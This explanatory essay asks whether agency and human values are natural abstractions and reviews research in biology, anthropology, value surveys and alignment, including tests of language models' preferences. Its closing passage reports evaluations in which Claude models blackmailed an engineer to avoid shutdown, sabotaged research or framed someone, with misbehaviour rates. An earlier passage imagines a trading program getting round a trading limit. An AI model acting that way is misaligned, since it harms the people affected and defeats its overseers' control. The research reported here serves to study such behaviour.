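If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli* bacteria, the cells gather around it. A cell's measurements of sugar are very noisy, so it tracks the trend over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell gathering information and making decisions, but their models contain only chemical reactions and feedback loops. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said he wanted a way to get from a mechanistic description of a system to one in terms of information and decisions, whether the system is a bacterium, a market or a neural network.

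Wentworth thinks it must be possible to define agency formally because biologists' intuitions about *E. coli* are useful and must have some source. That source might be a real pattern in bacteria, or the human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, even in printers. One way to tell is to check whether describing bacteria as having goals improves predictions of their behavior.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system such as a chess computer will do. The physical stance uses the state of its circuits, the design stance uses what its engineers built it to do, and the intentional stance uses the assumption that it wants to win and knows the rules. With almost no calculation, we can predict from this assumption that the computer will take an undefended queen, though we can't predict every move. A goal is then an abstraction, because it replaces a huge amount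 of detail about the circuits and keeps what an opponent needs to know.

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (Ruthenis, 2022) bases its argument on how systems learn. Suppose researchers train a thousand programs, each on a different game. Each learns tricks for its own game, and all they have in common is that they tend to win. A single program that had to play all thousand games could store every trick, but it would save memory by learning how to find winning actions under any rules. Ruthenis regards this general skill as agency, and as the natural abstraction over the separate tricks.

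A simple model, which Ruthenis quotes from an earlier paper, shows when the general skill is worth learning. Let P be the total effort spent on training and N the number of tasks. Let x be the amount of searching for good actions that the trained program does on each task, and f(x) the training effort it takes to produce a program that searches that well. If every task needs a different strategy, the total effort behind each one is

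(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and 500 units of training produce a program that does 5 units of search. With 10 tasks, a program that learns only tricks gets 100 units per task, compared with 55 for a program that searches. With 1,000 tasks, the figures are 1 and 5.5, so search is better.

Ruthenis calls the argument speculative, and it explains why systems might become agents rather than why observers would share a concept of agency. But if evolution and training fill the world with things that pursue goals, any learner that has to predict those things will benefit from the concept, though a learner in a simpler world may not. Ruthenis mentions a network trained on the platform game CoinRun. Researchers could recognise its representations of coins and enemies, whose positions changed from level to level, but could not make sense of its higher-level reasoning about the game, whose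 rules never changed.

### Seeing intentions in moving arrowheads

If goals are good summaries of behaviour, people from very different societies should recognise the same ones. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) asked pairs of adults in Berlin to act out chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing by steering two arrowheads around an empty computer screen. A third person watched and guessed the interaction, and all three earned one Deutschmark if the guess was correct. The researchers kept the four clearest recordings of each interaction. Twelve other German adults identified the interactions correctly 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance. They did best on chasing (88%) and worst on guarding (63%).

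The players might have relied on cues that only Germans would recognise, perhaps from cartoons. Barrett and colleagues therefore showed 20-second clips of four of the interactions to Shuar adults in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who live by hunting and gardening and had almost no experience with computers. Viewers chose between two answers for each clip, so guessing would score 50%. The 23 Shuar adults scored 79%, and 40 German adults scored 80%. Both groups made similar mistakes, most often by wrongly choosing "playing".

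This is stronger evidence than agreement alone, because each answer could be checked against the players' actual goal. But the viewers saw only the clearest clips and chose from labels that the researchers supplied, which can affect the results. German children recognised chasing only 40% of the time, possibly because many didn't know the word *verfolgen*. The experiment doesn't show that Shuar and German adults would sort unlabelled clips into the same groups. It also covered only two societies, so the researchers call their conclusion about universality tentative.

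People in different societies may recognise the same intentions but disagree about how much they matter. *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) asked people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to judge stories about wrongs such as theft, poisoning and physical harm. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly. The paper suggests that the heavy weight industrial societies give to intentions may be a fairly recent cultural norm. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* criticises the study for serious weaknesses in its theory and methods.

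Fieldwork in Madagascar helps to separate recognising an intention from blaming someone for it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people there expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. The punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people understand how intentions matter for other wrongs, and even for incest, but they think some acts do damage whatever anyone intended. Western law sometimes ignores intentions too, for example when it fines a driver who misread the speedometer.

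### A definition based on what a system would do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

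Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The mouse has a 0.30 chance of reaching the cheese if it tries to go left. If the researchers then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, trying to go left gives it a 0.70 chance. If the mouse switches to the left, it has adapted and is an agent under the definition.

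A further experiment can test whether the mouse cares about where it ends up or only about getting cheese. The mouse normally responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, which could reflect either. If it stops responding when the researchers make the chance of finding cheese the same in every square, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

This definition avoids a problem with an earlier one, which counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. The rock's behaviour fits the objective "block the pipe" perfectly, so the earlier definition could count it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock because they also consider what a system would do in other circumstances.

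They also prove that their procedure correctly finds every agent and its goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose the action with the best expected result and that experimenters can change how any variable responds to the others. Few real animals choose that well, and few experimenters could have that much control. A financial market would probably meet the definition of an agent, since traders respond when the effects of their trades change. But the proof doesn't cover a market as a single agent, because the market's preferences depend on the order of past trades.

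### The thermostat

A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20 °C. An engineer replaces the heater with a cooler but doesn't change the thermostat. When the room falls to 19 °C, the thermostat turns on the cooler, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat never changes its rule, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

The system can be expanded to include the people who designed the thermostat. If the designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have made it switch on above 20 °C instead. This larger system adapts, so it is an agent.

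| System | Rule for a heater | Rule for a cooler | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat alone | On below 20 °C | On below 20 °C | No |
| The thermostat with its design process | On below 20 °C | On above 20 °C | Yes |

The same applies to many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training stops, the program often can't adjust if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce different behaviour. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program. They see this as an insight, since simple systems often get their apparent goals from whatever made them.

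Bacteria may be another example. If someone poisoned the sugar, an *E. coli* cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations natural selection would favour cells that stayed away. But fixed programming doesn't always prevent adaptation. A language model with fixed weights may still act differently if told in its instructions that a tool now works in reverse.

### Four choices behind the answer

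In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, these choices make up a reference frame, and whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on the frame.

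| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Include the designers | Include only the device |
| Source of action | Treat the switch as the cause of the heating | Trace the cause back to the cold air |
| Goal | Accept any goal that fits the behaviour | Accept only a goal that predicts better than a mechanical rule |
| Adaptation | Count any change in output | Count only a change in the rule |

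The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be unclear even for people. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which can seem like part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how they use it. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in a model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own method.

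Goals are the hardest condition to define, because every behaviour fits some goal. Suppose a system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. Every action then earns the maximum possible reward, so the system pursues this "goal" perfectly. A rock could likewise have the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such goals requires a further rule, such as preferring simple goals or those that help with prediction.

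Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible, and some choices may be much better than others. The paper offers a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and leaves a precise definition of reference frames to later work.

### Velocity also depends on a frame

A concept can depend on a reference frame without being socially constructed or contested. If a train travels at 100 km/h and a passenger walks towards the front at 5 km/h, the passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and nobody argues about which is the real one.

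Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert a velocity from one frame to the other, but no general rule converts answers about agency between frames. Someone who learns that a thermostat alone is not an agent must still investigate its designers to find out whether the thermostat and designers together are one. The choice of frame, and whether people have good reasons for it, therefore matters much more for agency than for velocity.

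Agency would be a natural abstraction if different learners converged on a principle for choosing frames. Abel and colleagues mention one candidate, based on Dennett's idea, which is to choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. This works quite well for the thermostat. "It turns on below 20 °C" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 °C" are about equally short and make the same predictions while the heater works. When the engineer installs the cooler, only the first predicts the thermostat's behavior correctly. But if the designers find out about the cooler, only the second predicts that they will change the rule. So the best description of the device alone is mechanical, and the best description of the device with its designers includes a goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives the same answers.

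We could also draw an agent's boundaries where they best help us predict behaviour. If someone moves an ant colony's food, the colony reorganises its trails, even though each ant follows the same simple rules as before. We can predict where the next trail will form better by treating the whole colony as pursuing food than by treating each ant that way. But people with different questions may describe the colony differently. *A Phylogeny of Agents* suggests that an economist might see it as a market.

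The principle also depends on a learner's limits. A learner that could simulate every circuit in a chess computer with little computation would not need to assume that the computer has the goal of winning. To test the principle, researchers could give learners with different designs and goals the same questions about animals, machines and colonies, and see whether they put boundaries in the same places and assign the same goals.

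### Construct or natural kind?

Beard (2026), in *Agency is not a natural kind*, argues that agency is a construct that summarises many facts about how a system makes decisions. The summary works well when people deal with one another, but it may mislead them about AI. Beard's argument may still be compatible with the natural abstraction view, though it sounds like a rejection, because Beard also lists temperature as a useful construct, and temperature is one of the best examples of a natural latent.

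Beard's stronger objection is to the assumption that real agents maximise utility and that anything else is an imperfect agent. People usually support this assumption with the theorems about losing money through a series of trades. Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but has no preference between being either kind of writer and being a mediocre lawyer. A trader could talk this person into leaving a good writing career for law, and then leaving law for a bad writing career. But the person can avoid this by only accepting a career they prefer to their current one, which doesn't require them to rank writing against law or score every outcome on a single scale.

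One commenter replied that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that move, sense and handle things, but agreed that the utility maximiser is a drastic over-idealisation. The two positions are compatible, because learners might converge on a loose concept of something that pursues goals even if no single formula for it is right.

Beard also raises the possibility that describing AI systems as ruthless goal-seekers could influence how they behave, because such descriptions can end up in the text those systems learn from. This possibility doesn't arise for temperature, or for uranium. When the physicist Leo Szilard advised Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, he may have made them more careful, but his advice had no effect on the uranium. If descriptions do affect AI systems, "agent"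 could be an interactive category in Hacking's sense, and learners that agreed about today's AI systems might be wrong about later ones.

### A biological threshold

Biologists often want a stricter definition, because many things that nobody considers agents also tend to return to a stable state. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do this. The cell differs in where its standards come from. People decide what temperature a thermostat should maintain, whereas a cell dies unless its parts keep rebuilding it.

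The paper, from June 2026, separates four properties that researchers often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, using matter and energy from outside.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency*: it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it senses, what it can do, and the standards for its own survival.

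Systems don't all acquire these properties in the same order. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measurable signs of each property, so that experiments could show that a particular system lacks agency. This improves on definitions that treat agency as an unexplained property of living things. But the signs are provisional, and the paper proposes a research programme without reporting results.

Even successful measurements wouldn't settle which definition to use. Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a program by reinforcement learning as an agent because it adapts, but it doesn't rebuild its own hardware, so it would fall short of this theory's central biological case. A living cell rebuilds itself but may not adapt when someone poisons its food. An experiment can show which of these abilities a system has, but which one should define "agent" depends on what someone wants to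 explain. A biologist studying the origin of life has good reason to choose a different definition from an engineer testing software.

### Agents in law, politics and marketing

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. When an estate agent makes a deal within the limits the seller has set, the deal can bind the seller. A legal agent may show no initiative, while a novelist who works for nobody is an agent in the philosophical sense but not the legal one. A test of whether someone adapts their behaviour would therefore not show whether they have the authority to sign a contract for someone else.

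Responsibility raises a similar problem. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal did not need to find out whether the chatbot pursued goals. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay because a company is responsible for the information on its website.

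In politics, as Krause explains in *Agency*, the word has a normative function as well as a descriptive one, since democracy and the pursuit of justice depend on people's agency. Saying that a policy denies people agency is a criticism of the policy. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, argues that agency is essentially contested, as art is. This fits the political use much better than the biological one, because calling a bacterium an agent doesn't praise it.

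*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines how companies that sell AI use the phrase "agentic AI". In technical use, an agent can be any program that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps with a reward or a repeating loop. In everyday use, an agent deliberates, has intentions and may be morally responsible. Google's description of its AI agents mentions reasoning, planning and some autonomy, which suggests the everyday meaning. If critics object, a company can fall back on the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and stress that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

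They describe a typical agentic system as a loop. A language model writes text, the software uses it to operate a tool and returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the software meets a stopping condition. They consider this mostly an old design with a new label. But a simple mechanism doesn't rule out agency, since an ant colony also runs on simple rules. If the system finds that a tool has stopped working and reaches the same result another way, it adapts in much the sense that Kenton and colleagues require. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree that AI systems can have, and defines it as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

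LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history. Their criticism is strongest where the word's everyday meaning implies responsibility. They cite a headline about who is to blame when AI agents make mistakes. When a company calls its product an agent, blaming the product may seem natural, even though the company chose to release it and decided what it could do.

### Where a formal definition helps

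Mathematicians can prove useful results about a formal definition without claiming that it covers every meaning of the word. *General agents need world models* defines a general agent as a system that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a wide range of simple goals, and proves that any such system must contain a model of its world. The theorem is just as useful to someone who would rather call these systems "general goal-achievers".

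A definition of agency can also improve safety tests. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and controlling how much agency AI systems have, and argues that existing tests confuse agency with intelligence. A system may complete many tasks because it reasons well, but this doesn't show how persistently it would pursue a goal when circumstances change. Testers could check for persistence directly by changing what the system's actions do and seeing whether it finds another way to the same outcome. They would also have to specify what counts as part of the system, since a language model might show little agency alone and much more with tools, a memory and permission to keep running.

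The same definition would distort the concept if a court used it to assign blame or a legislature used it to decide who has rights. Suppose a bank's trading program finds a way around a limit on its trades and loses a client's savings. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat need to know whether the program would look for a way around a new limit too. A judge deciding who should repay the client needs to know what the bank promised, what it could have foreseen and who allowed the program to trade.

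## Testing the concept of human values

People who agree that a trading program pursues goals can still disagree about whether its goals are good. Definitions of agency don't resolve this disagreement, because a thief can adapt to new circumstances as well as a nurse can. A definition of human values has to specify what people care about and which of those concerns a machine should follow.

### Three claims about values

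The statement that human values are a natural abstraction can mean at least three things:

- *Valued things*: the things people care about, such as trees, friends and health, are natural abstractions.
- *Human values*: "what humans value" is itself a pattern that any learner would find if it studied people closely.
- *Goodness*: learners would converge on a concept of good even if they had never come across people.

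Suppose one neighbour wants to keep the tall tree between two gardens and the other wants to cut it down to get more sunlight. They couldn't have this argument without the concepts "tree" and "sunlight". A machine with the same concepts would understand what the argument was about, but it couldn't work out from them whose wishes mattered more. So the claim about valued things can be true even if the claim about human values is false.

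In a discussion of Wentworth's work, one contributor used shapes to explain how human values differ from goodness. Most civilisations would probably have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any aliens would think of the exact shape of a human body, but aliens who dealt with people would soon need a shorthand for it. The contributor thought that human values were probably more like the human body than the sphere.

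Different alignment plans need different concepts to be natural. An engineer who wants to find "what humans value" inside a trained system and point the system towards it needs only the concept of human values to be natural. Goodness itself must be natural if a capable AI is to work out what is good without human guidance. If only the things people value are natural, people can still tell a machine to leave the trees alone and expect it to understand which things they mean.

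In a 2021 comment, Wentworth explained that his 70% estimate from 2020 covered the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim about valued things, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that human values were themselves a natural abstraction, and later said he was agnostic about it. He thought niceness and cooperation were better candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds. In 2024 he still expected most human concepts to have counterparts in AI systems, but he was referring to concepts in general. These are one researcher's guesses, made when language models were much weaker than they are now.

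### "Tree" and "justice"

A learner can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it describes. Someone who had studied forests but never met a person could probably work out what people mean by "tree". Someone who had studied only game theory might work out part of what people mean by "justice", such as why groups punish cheats. But game theory alone wouldn't reveal the rest, because human ideas of justice also depend on each culture's history and on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents.

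Wentworth replied that natural abstractions have gaps between them. Two people can't have slightly different ideas of snow, so a rough indication is enough to pick out the right concept. This is plausible for snow but less so for justice, because rival conceptions of justice agree about many cases and differ about others. A learner that got close to one of them could be just as close to several more.

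An accident of history can produce a natural abstraction if enough copies of it exist. If only one tree were left on Earth, most of its DNA sequence would predict nothing about the rest of the world. Because there are billions of genetically similar trees, the sequence they share predicts a great deal. Human instincts about justice may be as accidental as a tree's genes, but billions of people share them, so representing them is useful to a learner that studies people. This argument supports the claim about human values but not the claim about goodness.

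A quick way to check whether a concept is natural is to see if people can grasp it from a few examples, without a formal definition. "Human values" seems to pass this test, but "evolutionary fitness" may not, since people usually misunderstand it until someone defines it. However, people can also grasp a concept that nothing fits. For example, they readily understand the idea of a voting rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, yet the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet them all.

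The concept of "what humanity values" could have the same problem. Suppose a town has to rank a park, a library and a clinic. A third of residents rank them in that order, a third rank them library, clinic, park, and a third rank them clinic, park, library. Majorities of two-thirds then prefer the park to the library, the library to the clinic, and the clinic to the park. Majority voting produces a cycle even though every resident has a clear ranking. A learner could know each resident's values perfectly and still find no ranking for the town as a whole.

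### Schwartz's value surveys

In the 1980s, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz began the best-known programme of research on values across cultures. His original questionnaire lists more than 50 values, such as wealth, loyalty and an exciting life, with a short explanation of each. People rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for values they oppose to 7 for values of supreme importance. Schwartz then looks at which ratings tend to correlate.

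Across studies in more than 80 countries, values usually fall into ten groups based on how people rate them, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. The groups can be arranged roughly in a circle. People who rate one group highly tend to give relatively high ratings to its neighbours and lower ratings to the groups on the opposite side. For example, power is opposite the values that concern other people's welfare, so people who rate power highly tend to rate those values lower.

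People in different countries also tend to have similar priorities. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared samples that included teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence was consistently among the most important values, and power was among the least important.

The most serious objection is that the questionnaire supplies the values and leaves people to interpret them. Two people can both give loyalty a 7 even if one means standing by friends and the other means obeying the state. The surveys therefore show that people relate value words to one another in similar ways, but not that they would make similar choices. People may also rate benevolence highly because it sounds good.

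The expected pattern was unclear in some samples from sub-Saharan Africa, India, Malaysia and poorer rural areas. Schwartz and his colleagues suspected that the questions were too abstract, so they replaced them with short descriptions of people and asked, "How much like you is this person?" The pattern then appeared in populations where they had expected the first questionnaire to fail. But when Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed a short version of the new questionnaire in 20 countries in 2008, they could separate only seven of the ten groups of values. They also found that average scores weren't comparable across all the countries, so an apparent difference between two nations might come from how people understood the questions.

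### Cooperation in 60 societies

Ethnographic records avoid some of these problems, because they describe what people praise and condemn in daily life. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues used records of 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

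The researchers searched the records for passages about these behaviours and noted whether people considered them good or bad. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because doing so showed dominance and a lack of fear. This case may be a conflict between two of the listed behaviours, bravery and respect for property.

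This is strong evidence that people in very different societies approve of the same broad kinds of cooperation. But the researchers looked only for the seven behaviours in their theory, so the study can't show that morality consists of cooperation. It would have missed rules about other things, such as the incest taboo in Madagascar. Most records also don't mention all seven behaviours, and fair division appears least often. When a record doesn't mention a behaviour, people there may not have cared about it, or the ethnographer may just not have written about it.

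Approval of each behaviour also doesn't determine what to do when two of them conflict. A manager choosing between hiring a nephew and a better-qualified stranger, for example, can't both help a relative and be fair. Curry and his colleagues accept that societies rank the seven behaviours differently. Their results and Schwartz's both suggest that people share many of the ingredients of morality but weight them differently, which is one of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. A definition that only lists the ingredients could therefore be accurate almost everywhere, but a formula that weights them would match only some societies.

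### Goodness without people

If morality solves problems of cooperation, other species might need some of the same solutions. Any group whose members can gain both by working together and by cheating would benefit from noticing who returns favours. This is probably the best argument for the claim about goodness.

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that the hypothesis has a limit, because human moral instincts appear to be adaptations to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Different human cultures would then be expected to share an idea of good, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. Most workers in an ant colony help close relatives reproduce instead of reproducing themselves, so a rule about treating strangers fairly might be useless there.

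Another commenter replied that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they have concepts of both. An intelligent ant could understand fairness between strangers without feeling any urge to practise it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim about goodness less useful for alignment, since an AI could also understand goodness without caring about it.

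Simulated agents that had never seen human data would provide a better test than language models, which can't settle the question because they learn from human writing. Researchers could give several populations of agents different cooperation problems, then check whether the agents developed a single category that included helping, returning favours and not stealing. They could also vary how closely related the agents were, to see whether populations of close relatives, like ant colonies, formed a different category.

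### Preferences that change with use

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many of their preferences while they act, choose and talk, including when they use AI systems. Researchers who measure values with surveys, by contrast, assume that people already have them.

They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. On a cold morning, someone may want to stay in bed but also plan to go running to get fit, think of herself as a runner, and value health. An app that followed her short-term wants would let her sleep, but one that followed any other layer would wake her up. Anyone writing a formula for her preferences has to specify which layer it describes.

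Each layer can change. People's priorities shift with age, and hunger can make them more impatient. Asking people what they value can also change their answers. They are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After a difficult choice, they often like the option they chose more than they did before. A video service that recommends music based on someone's taste may therefore create part of the taste it later measures.

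Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as a state that an AI system's actions can change, along with the rest of the world. Their goal for alignment is to keep those changes acceptable, which includes protecting people from manipulation and checking that people would endorse the changes on reflection. This approach addresses a weakness in formulas that treat preferences as fixed. However, it needs further definitions, including what counts as manipulation, and a persuasive system could also influence people's reflection.

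The evidence in *Natural Abstractions or Social Constructions* is strongest against definitions of human values based on everyday choices. Citing research in Schwartz's tradition, the paper accepts that abstract values are fairly persistent and that people across cultures organise them along shared dimensions. Its account is therefore compatible with a stable pattern at the most general level, where values give the least guidance about particular decisions.

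### Values as shared judgements

In the talk *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) described values and norms as the results of a social process in which people work out together what is acceptable. This process includes courts and legislatures as well as everyday disputes, such as an argument at work about who left the milk out. Hadfield rejects the idea that values are data stored in people's heads.

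On this view, a list of rules is a poor target for an AI system because the rules are incomplete and keep changing. A constitution can promise "due process", but people need courts to decide what it requires in a particular case. Hadfield wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members approve of. For example, a system that has learned only that it is bad to show just white men may produce absurd pictures when asked for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know not to do this, or would ask what the pictures were for.

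Hadfield recommends paying attention to what people punish. This should help a newcomer learn even arbitrary rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but can help hold a group together. Hadfield's group was testing whether AI agents learn a community's rules better when they are instructed to watch for punishment.

This account gives some support to the claim about human values. If everyone in a community punishes the same behaviour, an observer could learn the norm from any part of the community. But the norm can be unjust. A learner that watched what people punished in a slave-owning society would learn to return people who had escaped. It could predict every punishment correctly without learning whether any was deserved.

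*Full-Stack Alignment* tries to include the reasons behind values as well. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from others, but the ranking is the same either way. Similarly, a model based on preferences can represent the abolition of slavery only as a change in taste, though people who opposed slavery gave reasons that others could examine.

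Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call "thick models of value". These would separate values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms, and record how one value supports another, such as honesty mattering because it makes trust possible. A system could then apply these reasons to new situations. They also think plain written rules have too little structure for this. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who use a slur for themselves.

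In their comparison of the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A thick model also needs a way to decide what counts as a value. They suggest starting with things that most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. This works well for love, but at some times and places, most people would not have recognised the equality of enslaved people as a legitimate value. The model would therefore also need a way for a minority with good reasons to change what counts as a value.

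### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Most technical work on alignment uses much simpler models of value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, using the same set of questions for each. It reports that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 29 reported how many people had rated a model's answers.

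The table shows some of their main results and how often two raters gave the same answer. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
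| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Doesn't say which group's values it means | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The first row shows why kappa matters. If two raters each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers, they would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). The actual agreement was only a little higher, at 75%. The results about measurement and preferences are more reliable. Kappa was just 0.03 on whether papers treat values as individual or collective. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

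The choice of papers also made some of the results more likely. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers and collected later work that cited them. All four concern learning from human preferences or feedback, and three are about language models. In this kind of training, people usually compare two answers and choose the better one, so we should expect papers that build on it to rely on preferences. The review describes one influential tradition and provides much less information about theoretical work such as Wentworth's.

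That tradition still matters because companies train widely used AI systems with its methods. One of the four papers, from OpenAI, acknowledges that its method aligned a model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" and not to human values in any broader sense. A reader who saw only the phrase "aligned with human values" would not know whose preferences the model was aligned to.

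### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers can also test what values language models have learned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from each of many pairs. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

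They then looked for cycles, like the town's ranking of the park, the library and the clinic. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced cycles. A single scale of scores also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When larger models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

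Low rates of preference cycles show that a model has a consistent ranking, but not that the ranking is about values. A program that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would have no cycles. The open questions are better evidence, since the scores predicted answers in a different format. Still, the models were only describing choices, with no consequences.

More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned from overlapping data. If so, the similarity is only weak evidence that the models found a general concept of good. The models also shared some preferences that few people would defend. In one analysis, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Smart and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that models behave as utility theory predicts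 when their training is based on it.

### When the format changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, with and without a "no preference" option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had to choose one, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries when it could.

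There are two plausible explanations. GPT-4o may have been indifferent, and the forced choice may have made a trivial tendency look like a value, as if someone who had to choose between two identical coins kept picking the one on the left. Or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer while keeping a bias that could affect other decisions. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. Testing a model on practical decisions, such as dividing a fixed aid budget between similar disasters in different countries, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

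Khan and colleagues tested only the finding about countries, so their result doesn't overturn the evidence that larger models have consistent rankings. But their other experiments show that models' answers about values can depend on trivial details. They gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

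They also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as people from different countries were from one another. With a prompt they had optimised using examples, the ratio fell to 1.94. The models didn't reproduce national values well with either prompt, but the large improvement suggests that the first result partly reflected a bad prompt, so a model's failure to express a pattern doesn't prove that it hasn't learned it.

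Both groups tested models that companies have since replaced, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the problem with the method remains. Before treating a model's answers as its values, researchers should check that the answers stay the same when the order, the wording and the range of options change.

### Ethical training that carries over

If a model has a general concept of good, training it to behave well in one kind of situation should also affect its behaviour in very different ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this at Anthropic using older Claude models. In earlier fictional scenarios, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study measured how often models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios designed to elicit those actions.

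| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar scenarios | 15% |
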